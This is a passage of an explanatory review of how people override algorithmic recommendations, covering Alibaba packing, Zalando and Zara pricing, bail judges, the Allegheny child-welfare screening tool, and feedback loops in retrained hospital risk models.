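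The direction of the switch is therefore a good clue to the kind of deviation. If the worker chooses a smaller box and it closes, the algorithm's box was bigger than necessary. The finished parcel is the ground truth, so nobody has to pick a reason code. A switch to a larger box is harder to interpret, because the worker may have been saving effort, which Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe as a hypothesis, or the items may not have fitted in the algorithm's box.

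For information deviations, the obvious repair is to give the algorithm data on which items fold. For complexity deviations, a company could train workers to pack more tightly or stop asking them to. Sun and colleagues tested the second option, in three steps:

1. They used machine learning to predict which orders workers would move to a larger box.
2. They targeted the orders for which the predicted chance of an override was above 50%.
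3. For those orders, the new algorithm prescribed a larger box from the start.

The experiment ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages, according to a summary from Northwestern University's Kellogg School. Each order was randomly assigned to the new algorithm or the original one. Among targeted packages, workers switched to a larger box 29.5% of the time under the original algorithm and 23.8% under the new one. The new algorithm also cut the average packing time of those packages by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year.

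The drop in switching is weaker evidence than the drop in packing time. If the system prescribes the box that the worker would have chosen anyway, the worker's choice no longer counts as an override, even though the worker does exactly the same thing. This relabeling cannot shorten packing time.

The predictions were also too high. Workers with the original algorithm switched boxes on only 29.5% of the orders with a predicted chance above 50%. That is still about five times the overall rate of departures, so the model did find the difficult orders. But workers would not have upsized most of the targeted orders, and a larger box for those may waste cardboard. Miller acknowledges that box costs may rise but reports that the time saved is worth more.

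Adjusting an algorithm to follow its operators' overrides risks what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, but the researchers could use Alibaba's control group to check whether the adjustment was worthwhile.

### Instructions for people who only sometimes follow them

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider the Alibaba adjustment ad hoc and propose a general method. They represent what the operator actually does as a mixture:

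π_eff = θπ_alg + (1 − θ)π_base

Here π_alg is the algorithm's recommended policy, π_base is the policy the operator followed before the algorithm was introduced, and θ is the adherence level, between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.9, the operator follows the recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise reverts to the earlier policy. The designer looks for the recommendation that gives the best results under this partial adherence. An override log is a natural source for estimating θ.

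The best plan for an obedient operator can be a bad plan for a real one. Suppose a shop earns 10 from a product by its usual method. The algorithm has a two-step plan that earns 20, but if the manager carries out the first step and skips the second, the shop loses 100. A manager who follows each step with probability θ will earn on average:

(1 − θ) × 10 + θ × [θ × 20 − (1 − θ) × 100]

At θ = 0.9 this comes to 8.2, less than the shop earned without the algorithm. The plan pays off only if θ is above about 0.92; otherwise it is better to carry on as before.

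Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that even rare departures from the algorithm's plan can make the results arbitrarily worse than both the plan and the old habit. They tested their method only in simulations. Its basic version assumes that adherence is the same in every situation, which was clearly untrue in Alibaba's warehouses, but they offer extensions in which it varies.

### Blocking price changes at Zalando

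A company can also block overrides. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested this in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (2024) at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Each week, an algorithm forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts and picks a discount between 0% and 70%. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can then override the price, and their changes always lower it. In the period studied, overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and about 15% of revenue.

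The managers may know about a new fashion that is missing from the sales data. But they set one discount for a product across all countries, while the algorithm sets a separate one for each. In interviews, some said they distrusted the algorithm because they couldn't see how it worked. A second group of managers approves the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products, and checks only the overall level of discounts.

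To limit the risk, Huelden and colleagues began with overrides they expected to be bad. Before a price took effect, they used the company's forecasts to compare the expected profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference. The pilot included only the bottom half of the ranking, 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the managers' price changes for a randomly chosen part of these products and let the rest through. The managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not adjust their behaviour to it.

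Zalando randomised by product because charging customers different prices would be unfair. But a shopper who finds one black boot expensive may buy a similar one that is still discounted, and the sale would then count for the wrong group. The researchers reduced this problem by grouping similar products into clusters and randomising whole clusters.

In the pilot, blocking overrides left prices about a third higher. Sales fell by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because the managers' prices had produced little profit. For half of the products, the estimated profit at those prices was negative.

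A second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days, the company blocked every override in the treatment group. The table below shows the results for products with an approved override, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Overrides blocked | Change in sales | Change in revenue | Change in profit | 95% interval for profit |
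|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: those predicted to do badly | −65% | −60% | +237% | +178% to +295% |
| Second experiment: all | −39% | −38% | −13% | −29% to +4% |
| Second experiment: worse half by prediction | −27% | −21% | +11% | −9% to +30% |
| Second experiment: better half by prediction | −50% | −51% | −32% | −54% to −11% |

The managers' overrides in the better half of the ranking were worth keeping, since blocking them cut profit by about a third. Overrides as a whole had no clear effect on profit, so a company that looked only at the average might have concluded that they didn't matter.

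The case for blocking the worse half is less settled. Huelden and colleagues attribute the insignificant result in the second experiment to low statistical power, but that can't be the whole explanation. The two experiments drew on roughly the same half of the ranking, yet their intervals, +178% to +295% and −9% to +30%, do not overlap. The countries and dates differed, and percentages of a small profit are unstable, so the pilot's 237% is a poor guide to what a permanent block would earn.

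Two weeks is also a short time in fashion. Managers often discount a product because they expect to have too much left over, and a two-week profit figure leaves out what the unsold stock will earn or cost later. People may also take time to adapt. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes an experiment in which a pharmacy chain gave store managers authority over prices. The managers began to use that authority only after two months.

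### Why some price changes beat the algorithm

A forecast can pick out good overrides even though the algorithm has already used a forecast to choose its own price. Huelden and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm works under limits, such as a maximum discount and a maximum week-to-week change, which protect the company from extreme prices based on uncertain forecasts. A manager can exceed these limits. When the forecast also supports the manager's price, two fairly independent sources indicate that the limit is too strict for that product.

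If this is right, engineers could use the good overrides to find out where to relax the limits. Blocking overrides made prices vary more between countries, which suggests that the bad ones did harm partly because they applied a single discount to all countries. Telling managers this might not help much, because an average category contains about 39,000 products and nobody can price each one by hand for every country. A tool that adapts a manager's discount to each market might help more. Huelden and colleagues tested neither remedy, nor did they test keeping the better half of overrides and blocking the rest.

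Two retail studies suggest that operators have useful knowledge when a tool has little data. Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a car parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that merchants there overrode 71.24% of a tool's recommendations and that profitability fell by 5.77%. But overrides raised profitability for products in their growth stage, when the tool had little sales history to learn from, and lowered it for products in decline. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found similarly that managers' overrides of a large retailer's forecasts helped when historical data were scarce or conditions uncertain, and could do harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders. That study used ordinary company records rather than an experiment, so it is weaker evidence that the overrides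 caused these effects.

Overrides also change the data the algorithm learns from. When a manager cuts a price, the forecaster is later trained on sales at that price instead of the one the algorithm chose. Charles River Associates, a consultancy, summarises an analysis in which early interventions were valuable because they improved this learning. A manager's deep discount can supply data on a price that the algorithm's limits would have ruled out, and a company that blocks all overrides would lose that data.

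### Letting managers choose the goal instead of the price

More recent tests at Zalando took the managers' decision to a different level. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe a new algorithm for sales events such as Black Friday. Previously, staff had adjusted the old system's discounts by hand, mostly to reach a target average discount. The new algorithm chooses the discount d for each product that maximises:

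LTP(d) + α × NMV(d)

LTP is long-term profit, including an estimate of what the remaining stock will earn later. NMV is net merchandise value, roughly the revenue from the sale after returns and tax. α is the weight the company gives to immediate revenue. At α = 0.5, the algorithm trades up to 50 cents of long-term profit for one more euro of revenue. The system calculates a full set of discounts for each of several values of α, and staff compare the forecasts and choose a set. They can still intervene by hand in unforeseen circumstances.

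In 23 experiments across 12 markets during 2023 and 2024, the company compared this algorithm with the old system plus manual changes. Profit was 6% higher with the new algorithm (95% interval 0.8% to 11%), and revenue showed no clear change. Some of the gain may come from removing bad manual changes, but the new algorithm also forecast demand by the day instead of the week and optimized for a different goal. Because the experiments changed all of this together, they can't isolate the effect of the overrides.

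Taking away the right to override may make people less willing to use an algorithm. In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found that participants were more willing to adopt a pricing algorithm when it only made recommendations than when they had to hand over the decision. Adoption fell with experience in both conditions. Zalando's blocking experiments could not detect such a reaction because the category managers did not know their prices were being blocked, but they would notice a permanent block.

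### What feedback changed at Zara

Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, let managers override recommended prices but tried to persuade them not to. One manager per country sets end-of-season prices, deciding every week how far to mark down each group of similarly priced clothes. In 2008, Zara tested a system that recommended the prices likely to bring in the most revenue. Revenue from clearance sales rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries. Zara then introduced the system more widely and expected managers to follow it, partly because their pay depended on the revenue they generated.

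*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that during the winter 2010 sales, managers followed 61% of the pricing system's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46.4% in countries with franchises. They usually overrode the system to cut prices further. The median recommendation was no markdown, while the median markdown that managers chose was almost 20%.

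The log didn't record reasons, so the researchers looked for patterns in when managers overrode the system. Before the system arrived, managers' rule of thumb was to cut the price if the current rate of sales would leave stock at the end of the season. The system's screen still showed how long the stock would last, and managers were apparently still trying to clear their stock. In countries with Zara's own shops, each extra week of stock raised the probability of an override by 0.9 percentage points, and the figure for franchises was similar.

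An invented example shows why that can be a mistake. A shop has 1,000 coats that cost €100 in season and €50 now. It sells 100 a week and has six weeks left, so at this price it will sell 600 coats for €30,000 and have 400 left. If a cut to €40 raises sales to 120 a week, the shop will sell 720 coats and have 280 left, but it will take only €28,800.

The old rule also encouraged managers to merge price groups, because fewer groups meant fewer decisions. With each additional price group, managers of Zara's own shops became 2.6 points more likely to override, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely, perhaps because they preferred to leave harder problems to the system.

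In summer 2011, Zara began showing managers a score: their clearance revenue so far as a share of what the original stock would have been worth at full price. For the coats above, the score would be 30 without the price cut and 28.8 with it. This feedback had no significant effect on adherence. A year later, Zara added the manager's own score for the same week and type of clothing in the previous year. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops. A score of 30 probably means little to a manager without an earlier score to compare it with.

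Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. The researchers used the managers of Zara's own shops as a comparison group because they had helped to design the system and already followed it more often. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also found that adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the system least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of both changes would probably have happened anyway, since managers with very high or low adherence in one season tend to be closer to average in the next.

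By winter 2013, adherence was higher than in 2010 and Zara's revenue measure had improved overall, but other changes over those three years could have contributed. The best evidence that managers should follow the system is still the 2008 pilot, in which the recommendations were better on average. Many individual overrides could still have been right. Zara never blocked overrides at random, so nobody knows whether the overrides its managers stopped making were the bad ones.

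## Bail and child protection: judging overrides when many outcomes are never seen

A bail judge's override, unlike a retail manager's price change, can prevent the outcome that would show whether it was right. Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with a recommendation from an algorithm that estimates the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. If a judge releases a defendant despite a recommendation of jail, the court later finds out what the defendant did, but if the judge jails a defendant despite a recommendation of release, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved.

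The observed outcomes are selective labels, and *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) points out that the cases with these labels are not a random sample.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same low risk score and the system recommends releasing them all. The judge releases 80 and detains 20. The table shows two possibilities for the judge's skill.

| | Judge recognises the risky defendants | Judge detains at random |
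|---|---|---|
| Misconduct among the 80 released | 12 (15%) | 12 (15%) |
| Misconduct the 20 detained would have committed | 8 (40%) | 3 (15%) |
| True rate for all 100 | 20% | 15% |

The court's records contain only the first row, so they look the same whether the judge's overrides were valuable or worthless.

Retraining the system on the 80 released defendants will teach it a risk of 15%. If the judge was skilled, that is too low, and the new model will recommend releasing people the judge was right to hold. If engineers instead treat each detention as proof of danger, the model will learn a risk of 32%, which is too high in both columns. It will also copy the judge's reasons for detaining people. If the judge wrongly distrusts people with out-of-state addresses, the model will recommend detaining them, and once they are in jail no outcome can correct the error.

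*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a model's error on accepted cases keeps falling until its parameter reaches the largest permitted value. Low error on those cases can therefore lead training in the wrong direction.

### Comparing 62 judges with one algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes on average. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judge received a report on each defendant with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The system recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for a new arrest and release for everyone else, sometimes with regular check-ins.

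Judges overrode 54% of the detention recommendations and 12% of the release recommendations. The system recommended release much more often, so slightly more than half of all overrides were detentions, which leave no outcome to check.

Some judges also override because they are stricter or more lenient than the system's designers, which does not measure their skill at judging risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 85% who had the lowest risk scores. Her overrides improve accuracy if the defendants she releases commit less misconduct than those the algorithm would have released.

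The algorithm's 85% would include some people whom this judge detained, and the evidence about them comes from other judges. This court assigns cases to judges by shift, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less by chance. Different judges should therefore see similar defendants on average.

Suppose one judge releases 80% of a group and 12% of those released commit misconduct. A second releases 90% and sees 13%, and a third releases 95% and sees 13.5%. A line through these points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone were released. Angelova and her co-authors fitted such lines across the 62 judges for defendants below each of a series of risk-score cutoffs, and used them to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

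They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points.

They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than chance. Releasing defendants at random would give the average misconduct rate for all defendants, about 14.7%, whatever share were released. The rate among defendants the judges released was 15.9%. The 69% figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The 90% figure is much more certain, with a range that starts at about 78%.

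### What set the better judges apart

The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank them, even with an average of 610 cases each. Angelova and colleagues instead put judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm in a weaker group and everyone else in a stronger group. A judge with an 85% probability of doing worse therefore counts as stronger, so the stronger group is rather mixed. Even so, its overrides reduced misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the weaker group's overrides raised it by 3.5 points.

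The two groups overrode the system about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, gender, race, party and legal training did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Judges who had been police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but with so many characteristics tested, one such result could easily be chance.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used information outside the algorithm:

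- Weaker judges were more likely than stronger ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, neither of which predicts misconduct well.
- They were readier to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which do predict it.
- After hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, weaker judges released 5.6 points fewer people over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate barely moved, though the gap between the groups is itself only borderline significant.
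- In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

The researchers also trained a model for each group of judges to predict the group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The stronger judges did better than their model, but the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the weaker judges would have done better by applying their own habits consistently.

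It is less clear what the stronger judges knew. Adding details from the report to the model explained almost none of their advantage, even though judges in this court usually decide from the report before the hearing. The stronger judges may also have set better release conditions. They were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar measures, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If these measures reduce misconduct, part of what the study counts as skill in choosing whom to release is skill in helping people after release. A system that learned only to copy whom these judges released would not learn that second skill.

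The paper suggests training judges to ignore race and to consider what a defendant can afford before setting money bail, and giving them regular feedback on the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. Nobody has tested these ideas on the judges. The feedback also has a selective-labels problem, because a judge would hear about people she should have detained but never about people she should have released. Over time, that could make judges stricter without making them more accurate.

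The obvious way to retrain the system is to learn from the stronger judges' overrides and give other judges' overrides little or no weight. Singh and colleagues proposed a similar weighting for clinicians, but they estimated skill partly from agreement with the model being trained. Random assignment lets a court estimate skill from outcomes instead. The estimates also show some consistency over time. After adjusting for noise, performance in the earlier half of each judge's cases had a correlation of 0.64 with performance in the later half. A court could use these estimates to weight groups of judges, but most individual judges would need more cases before anyone could safely call them good or bad.

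### How much depends on the assumptions

The line through the judges' results does a great deal of work, as the last row of this table shows.

| Test | Share of judges doing worse than the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% |
| Line extended only as far as the most lenient judge, with limits on what the rest could have done | at least 87% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% |
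| Separate estimates by race, age, education or seriousness of charge | at least 74% |
| Comparison with a more complex algorithm | 95% |
| No extrapolation, with every detained defendant counted as safe or every one as dangerous | 0% to 98% |

Without some assumption about the detained defendants, the data are compatible with almost any conclusion. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches a similar general result. When a judge sees information that is missing from the data, researchers can often give only a range for how well an algorithm would have performed. Precise estimates require a further assumption, such as that cases with the same recorded details have the same average outcome whether or not their outcomes were observed.

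The extrapolation in the bail study is more credible than most because many judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups, so the lines did not have to extend far beyond the observed release rates. It assumes that judges in the same shift receive comparable cases, and the defendants' recorded characteristics were consistent with that.

A harder objection is that judges may have aims other than preventing misconduct. The law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a judge might quietly release a parent who would otherwise lose a job, and the study would count any resulting misconduct as a lack of skill. This is less likely to be a general explanation because the results were similar across types of defendant. The study also measures new crime by arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

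Judges' own interests can also affect whether they follow a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because it changed what the judge risked by making them. In such cases a judge may accept a recommendation only to avoid blame, so engineers should be wary of treating acceptances as agreement.

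### A scoring fault at a child-abuse hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how people respond to wrong scores in real work. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report of abuse or neglect, meaning send someone to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version used the highest score from two models, one predicting whether the authorities would remove a child from home and the other whether someone would report the child again. If the removal score was 18 or more, the tool displayed a flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

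For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with a criminal record could look as if they had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could study the effect in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* because the county had stored the score each worker saw and the inputs used at the time. They could recalculate the inputs from the underlying records, obtain the score the tool should have shown, and compare it with the score the worker saw. Most of the displayed scores were right or close to right.

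| Reports compared | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all others | about 30% |
| Flag displayed, all reports | 66% |
| Flag displayed by mistake | 57% |

Workers departed from the score more often when it was too low. Among reports that should have had a flag, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw. These decisions also look sound. When workers investigated reports whose displayed score of 11–15 should have been higher, more than half led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

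The evidence about scores that were too high is weaker. In a second paper with the main title *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted only 41 reports with a mistaken flag, so the nine-point difference in the table could easily be chance. They also compared these reports with unflagged ones that had similar correct scores. Workers seemed to screen in the wrongly flagged reports more often, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the paper's standard for significance, but together they are a possible sign of automation bias. Workers may have resisted some mistaken flags but still followed too many.

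None of this proves that workers noticed the errors. The fault did not occur at random, and neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce it. A worker who relied mainly on the caller's story would also have screened in more of the underestimated reports, because those children were at higher risk. But workers did not ignore the tool. After it was introduced, the screen-in rate for reports that deserved a flag rose from 58% to 71%.

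The "correct" score is also only what the model was meant to output, and it can be wrong about a child. Some recalculated scores used details that changed after the call, such as who the suspected abuser was. Only investigated reports can lead to services, so the outcomes are again selective labels.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers coped well because they could still look up the family's records themselves and because many had learned the job before the tool existed. New workers may never get into the habit of checking the records, so the researchers raise the possibility of training people to consult other sources. They are unsure whether the tool should also display its inputs, which might have helped workers spot a false zero or might have led them to trust the summary and stop checking the records.

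Human decisions also narrowed a racial gap. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the tool alone would have screened in 66% of reports involving Black children and 51% of other reports. Workers using the tool screened in 62% and 53%, a nine-point gap that was the same as before the tool was introduced. But Rittenhouse and co-authors, in a paper accepted in May 2026, found that the tool reduced racial disparities in both screening and removals from home.

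### How the county changed the tool

The county fixed the database queries and replaced the tool with a second version at the end of 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) explains the changes. The developers dropped the model that predicted repeat reports, partly because staff did not find its high-scoring cases convincing. Some of those cases were custody disputes in which people kept calling about the same issue. The developers added the nature of the allegation, which staff had always relied on and the first version had left out. They also removed data on public benefits, because the records no longer matched those used to build the model.

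In a survey by Allegheny County (2019), 72% of call screeners said scores occasionally seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they seemed inaccurate a moderate amount of the time.

The new version makes investigation the default for the highest-risk reports involving a child of 16 or younger, about 24% of all reports. A supervisor who overrides this default must give the county a written reason.

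The county still had the problem of selective labels, though. It had 82,211 records of children named in reports between 2010 and 2014, but it trained the new model on only the 45,801 that earlier workers had screened in, so the model had no training data on the other 44%.

Vaithianathan and colleagues partly made up for the missing outcomes with hospital records, which exist for children whether or not anyone investigated. The odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high for children with high-risk reports as for other children in the data. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41) than for non-Black children (1.89). As a check, the researchers also looked at cancer, which the score should not predict. They found no clear link overall but did find one among non-Black children, so part of the injury result may reflect something other than abuse.

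### Learning when some outcomes are missing

Most organisations have no outside record like the hospital's. As an alternative, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in a missing outcome where experts decide similar cases in the same way. The usual statistical corrections give more weight to cases with known outcomes that resemble the missing ones, but if every expert detains a certain kind of defendant, there are no such cases. The danger is that the method will copy experts' shared mistakes into the training data, for example if most judges in a court wrongly distrust out-of-state addresses.

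A related approach is to ask experts for the missing outcomes. After a cardiac arrest, doctors' treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery is observed, and *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) collects expert judgements about what would have happened to the others. It does not try to assign every patient a single corrected outcome, which seems wise because nobody can check the experts' answers.

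*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) changes the recommendations instead. The system can recommend yes, recommend no or make no recommendation, and its designer chooses among these based on how the person is likely to respond. Suppose half of a company's job applicants come from backgrounds familiar to the hiring manager. Working alone, the manager is right about 95% of these applicants and 60% of the rest, while a hiring tool is right about 80% of each group. If the manager always follows the tool, 80% of decisions will be right. If the tool gives advice only on the unfamiliar applicants and the manager follows it, 87.5% will be right.

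Engineers must train such a tool on where people go wrong, as well as on which applicants turn out well. McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online experiment in which participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The best version assumed that people would follow advice only when they were unsure. Participants who used it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone. The experiment was artificial, and the approach requires data on which human decisions were mistakes, but data from a bail court would not show which detentions were wrongful.

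Their paper also suggests varying the recommendations at random and comparing the overall results. A court could show the recommendation in a random half of its cases, then compare detentions and misconduct between the two halves. This would measure whether the advice helps, including the effect of any overrides, without guessing what detained people would have done if released. It would not show which individual overrides were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that deliberately showing child-protection workers wrong scores would be unethical. Randomised trials are still possible in this field, and Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) cites one by Mills and colleagues.

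## Patient risk models: retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Because of selective labels, a court has no outcome for the people it detains. A hospital usually finds out what happened to its patients, but if staff acted on a prediction, the outcome partly reflects what they did.

Hospitals use risk models to estimate how likely a patient is to die, develop sepsis or suffer some other harm within a set time. A model learns from past records which test results and vital signs tend to come before the harm, and the software alerts staff when a patient's estimated risk reaches a threshold. Engineers can refit the model to new records as they arrive.

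Suppose the alert threshold is a 20% risk of deterioration. The model flags 100 patients with similar readings, of whom 40 would deteriorate untreated. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of those cases, so the record shows that only 10 of the 100 patients deteriorated. A model retrained on this record estimates the risk for such patients at 10%, which is below the threshold. The next 100 such patients get no alert and no early treatment, and 40 of them deteriorate.

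Keeping the old records in the training data only delays this. If engineers start with one year of records from before the alerts and add a year of records with alerts each time they retrain the model, its risk estimate falls from 40% to 25%, then 20%, then 17.5%, and the alerts stop.

The 10% forecast is correct for patients whom the old alert protects, but becomes wrong when the new model replaces that alert. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) traces the error to this replacement, because the old score was one of the causes of the outcomes. Scotland had to consider the problem when it developed a fourth version of its score for the risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* points out that family doctors could already see the third version and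 might be acting on it.

The record is also a poor basis for judging staff. It makes 90 of the 100 alerts look false, although 30 of those 90 prevented harm. An instructor who reviewed these cases by outcome alone would tell clinicians that they had overreacted, and clinicians who believed this would start to override alerts that work.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

A loop can also run the other way and reinforce a model's prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that helps decide who gets ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is scarce and risky, so the hospital doesn't offer it to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant.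 That patient and others like them go without ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital's data won't show this because none of them receive it.

Their example of the loop in which treatment hides the risk is a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure stays at a safe level, and so the model appears to have overestimated the danger.

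If staff respond to a high risk score by treating the patient, the prediction tends to look too pessimistic, and if they withhold treatment, it tends to look right. Measured accuracy is therefore a bad guide to whether a model needs retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients and still predict well after deployment, while a decline in a model's ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping. Engineers who retrain only when accuracy falls could disable a useful model and keep a harmful one.

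### Early simulations

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated the self-confirming loop with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. Their model predicted which patients would die, and at first it wrongly flagged 20% of those who would survive. When a simulated clinician trusted one of these false alarms, the patient got palliative care instead of treatment and died, so the error entered the training data as a correct prediction.

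When clinicians trusted the model completely, the share of survivors it wrongly flagged rose with each update. The share rose much more slowly when they followed the model only some of the time. Adam and colleagues conclude that hospitals should train clinicians in the limits of such models. This is one of the few cases where training the operator also protects the system's training data.

The simulation also showed that a standard measure, AUC, can miss the damage. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who dies above one who survives. In one test, AUC stayed level over 50 updates while false alarms multiplied. AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so if everyone's score rises together, the ranking stays the same but more survivors cross the alert threshold.

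Earlier research had recommended retraining on the latest year alone, to adapt quickly to changes in the hospital. Once the model was influencing the outcomes it was retrained on, this was among the worst options, because it discarded the older records that the model had not affected. But all these results depend on the assumption that every false prediction a clinician trusts leads to a death, and Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis.

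In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the feedback loop that arises when a model's warnings lead to successful treatment. They published the final results in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). They changed a patient's recorded outcome from harm to no harm whenever a simulated clinician acted on a correct warning and the treatment succeeded. They varied how often this happened, from 5% to 75% of correct warnings, and set each model's threshold to catch 90% of the patients who came to harm.

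| Scenario | Measure | Loss relative to a model with no influence on care |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a mortality model once after use | Specificity | 9–39% |
| Build a mortality model after a kidney-injury model has been in use | Specificity | 8–15% |
| Use both models at the same time | Share of predictions both valid and correct | 1–28% |

Specificity here is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. In the preprint, one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 when only one correct warning in 20 had prevented a death. The model would then wrongly flag 73 of every 100 survivors instead of 56.

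That figure probably overstates the usual effect. Averaged over all the rounds of retraining, specificity at the same 5% success rate fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Raising the success rate from 5% to 50% lowered specificity only a little further, to 0.41, so prevented deaths may not be the main cause. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly cleared, to represent neglect. To catch 90% of deaths, the model then has to lower its threshold enough to flag some of these apparently healthy patients, which also flags many more survivors.

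The kidney scenario is harder for a hospital to notice because no model is retrained. Of 1,074 deaths in the training data for the new mortality model, 404 had followed a kidney injury. If half of the correct kidney warnings succeeded, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data. The team building the mortality model might not know that another department's software had altered the training data.

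When the two models ran together, acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and left the other prediction out of date. Retraining can't fix that. Vaid and colleagues recommend recalculating every prediction after a change in treatment, which requires new measurements each time.

### What hospital data have added

The simulations relied on guesses about how often a warning changes what happens to a patient. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this for CHARTwatch, a model that has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34, and whether they agreed was associated with what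 they did next.

The team then simulated retraining under a range of conditions. In the condition closest to CHARTwatch, 10% of correct warnings prevented the harm. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, though the losses added up over time. Vaid and colleagues had found a drop of 9.5% after one retraining, with warnings preventing harm half as often.

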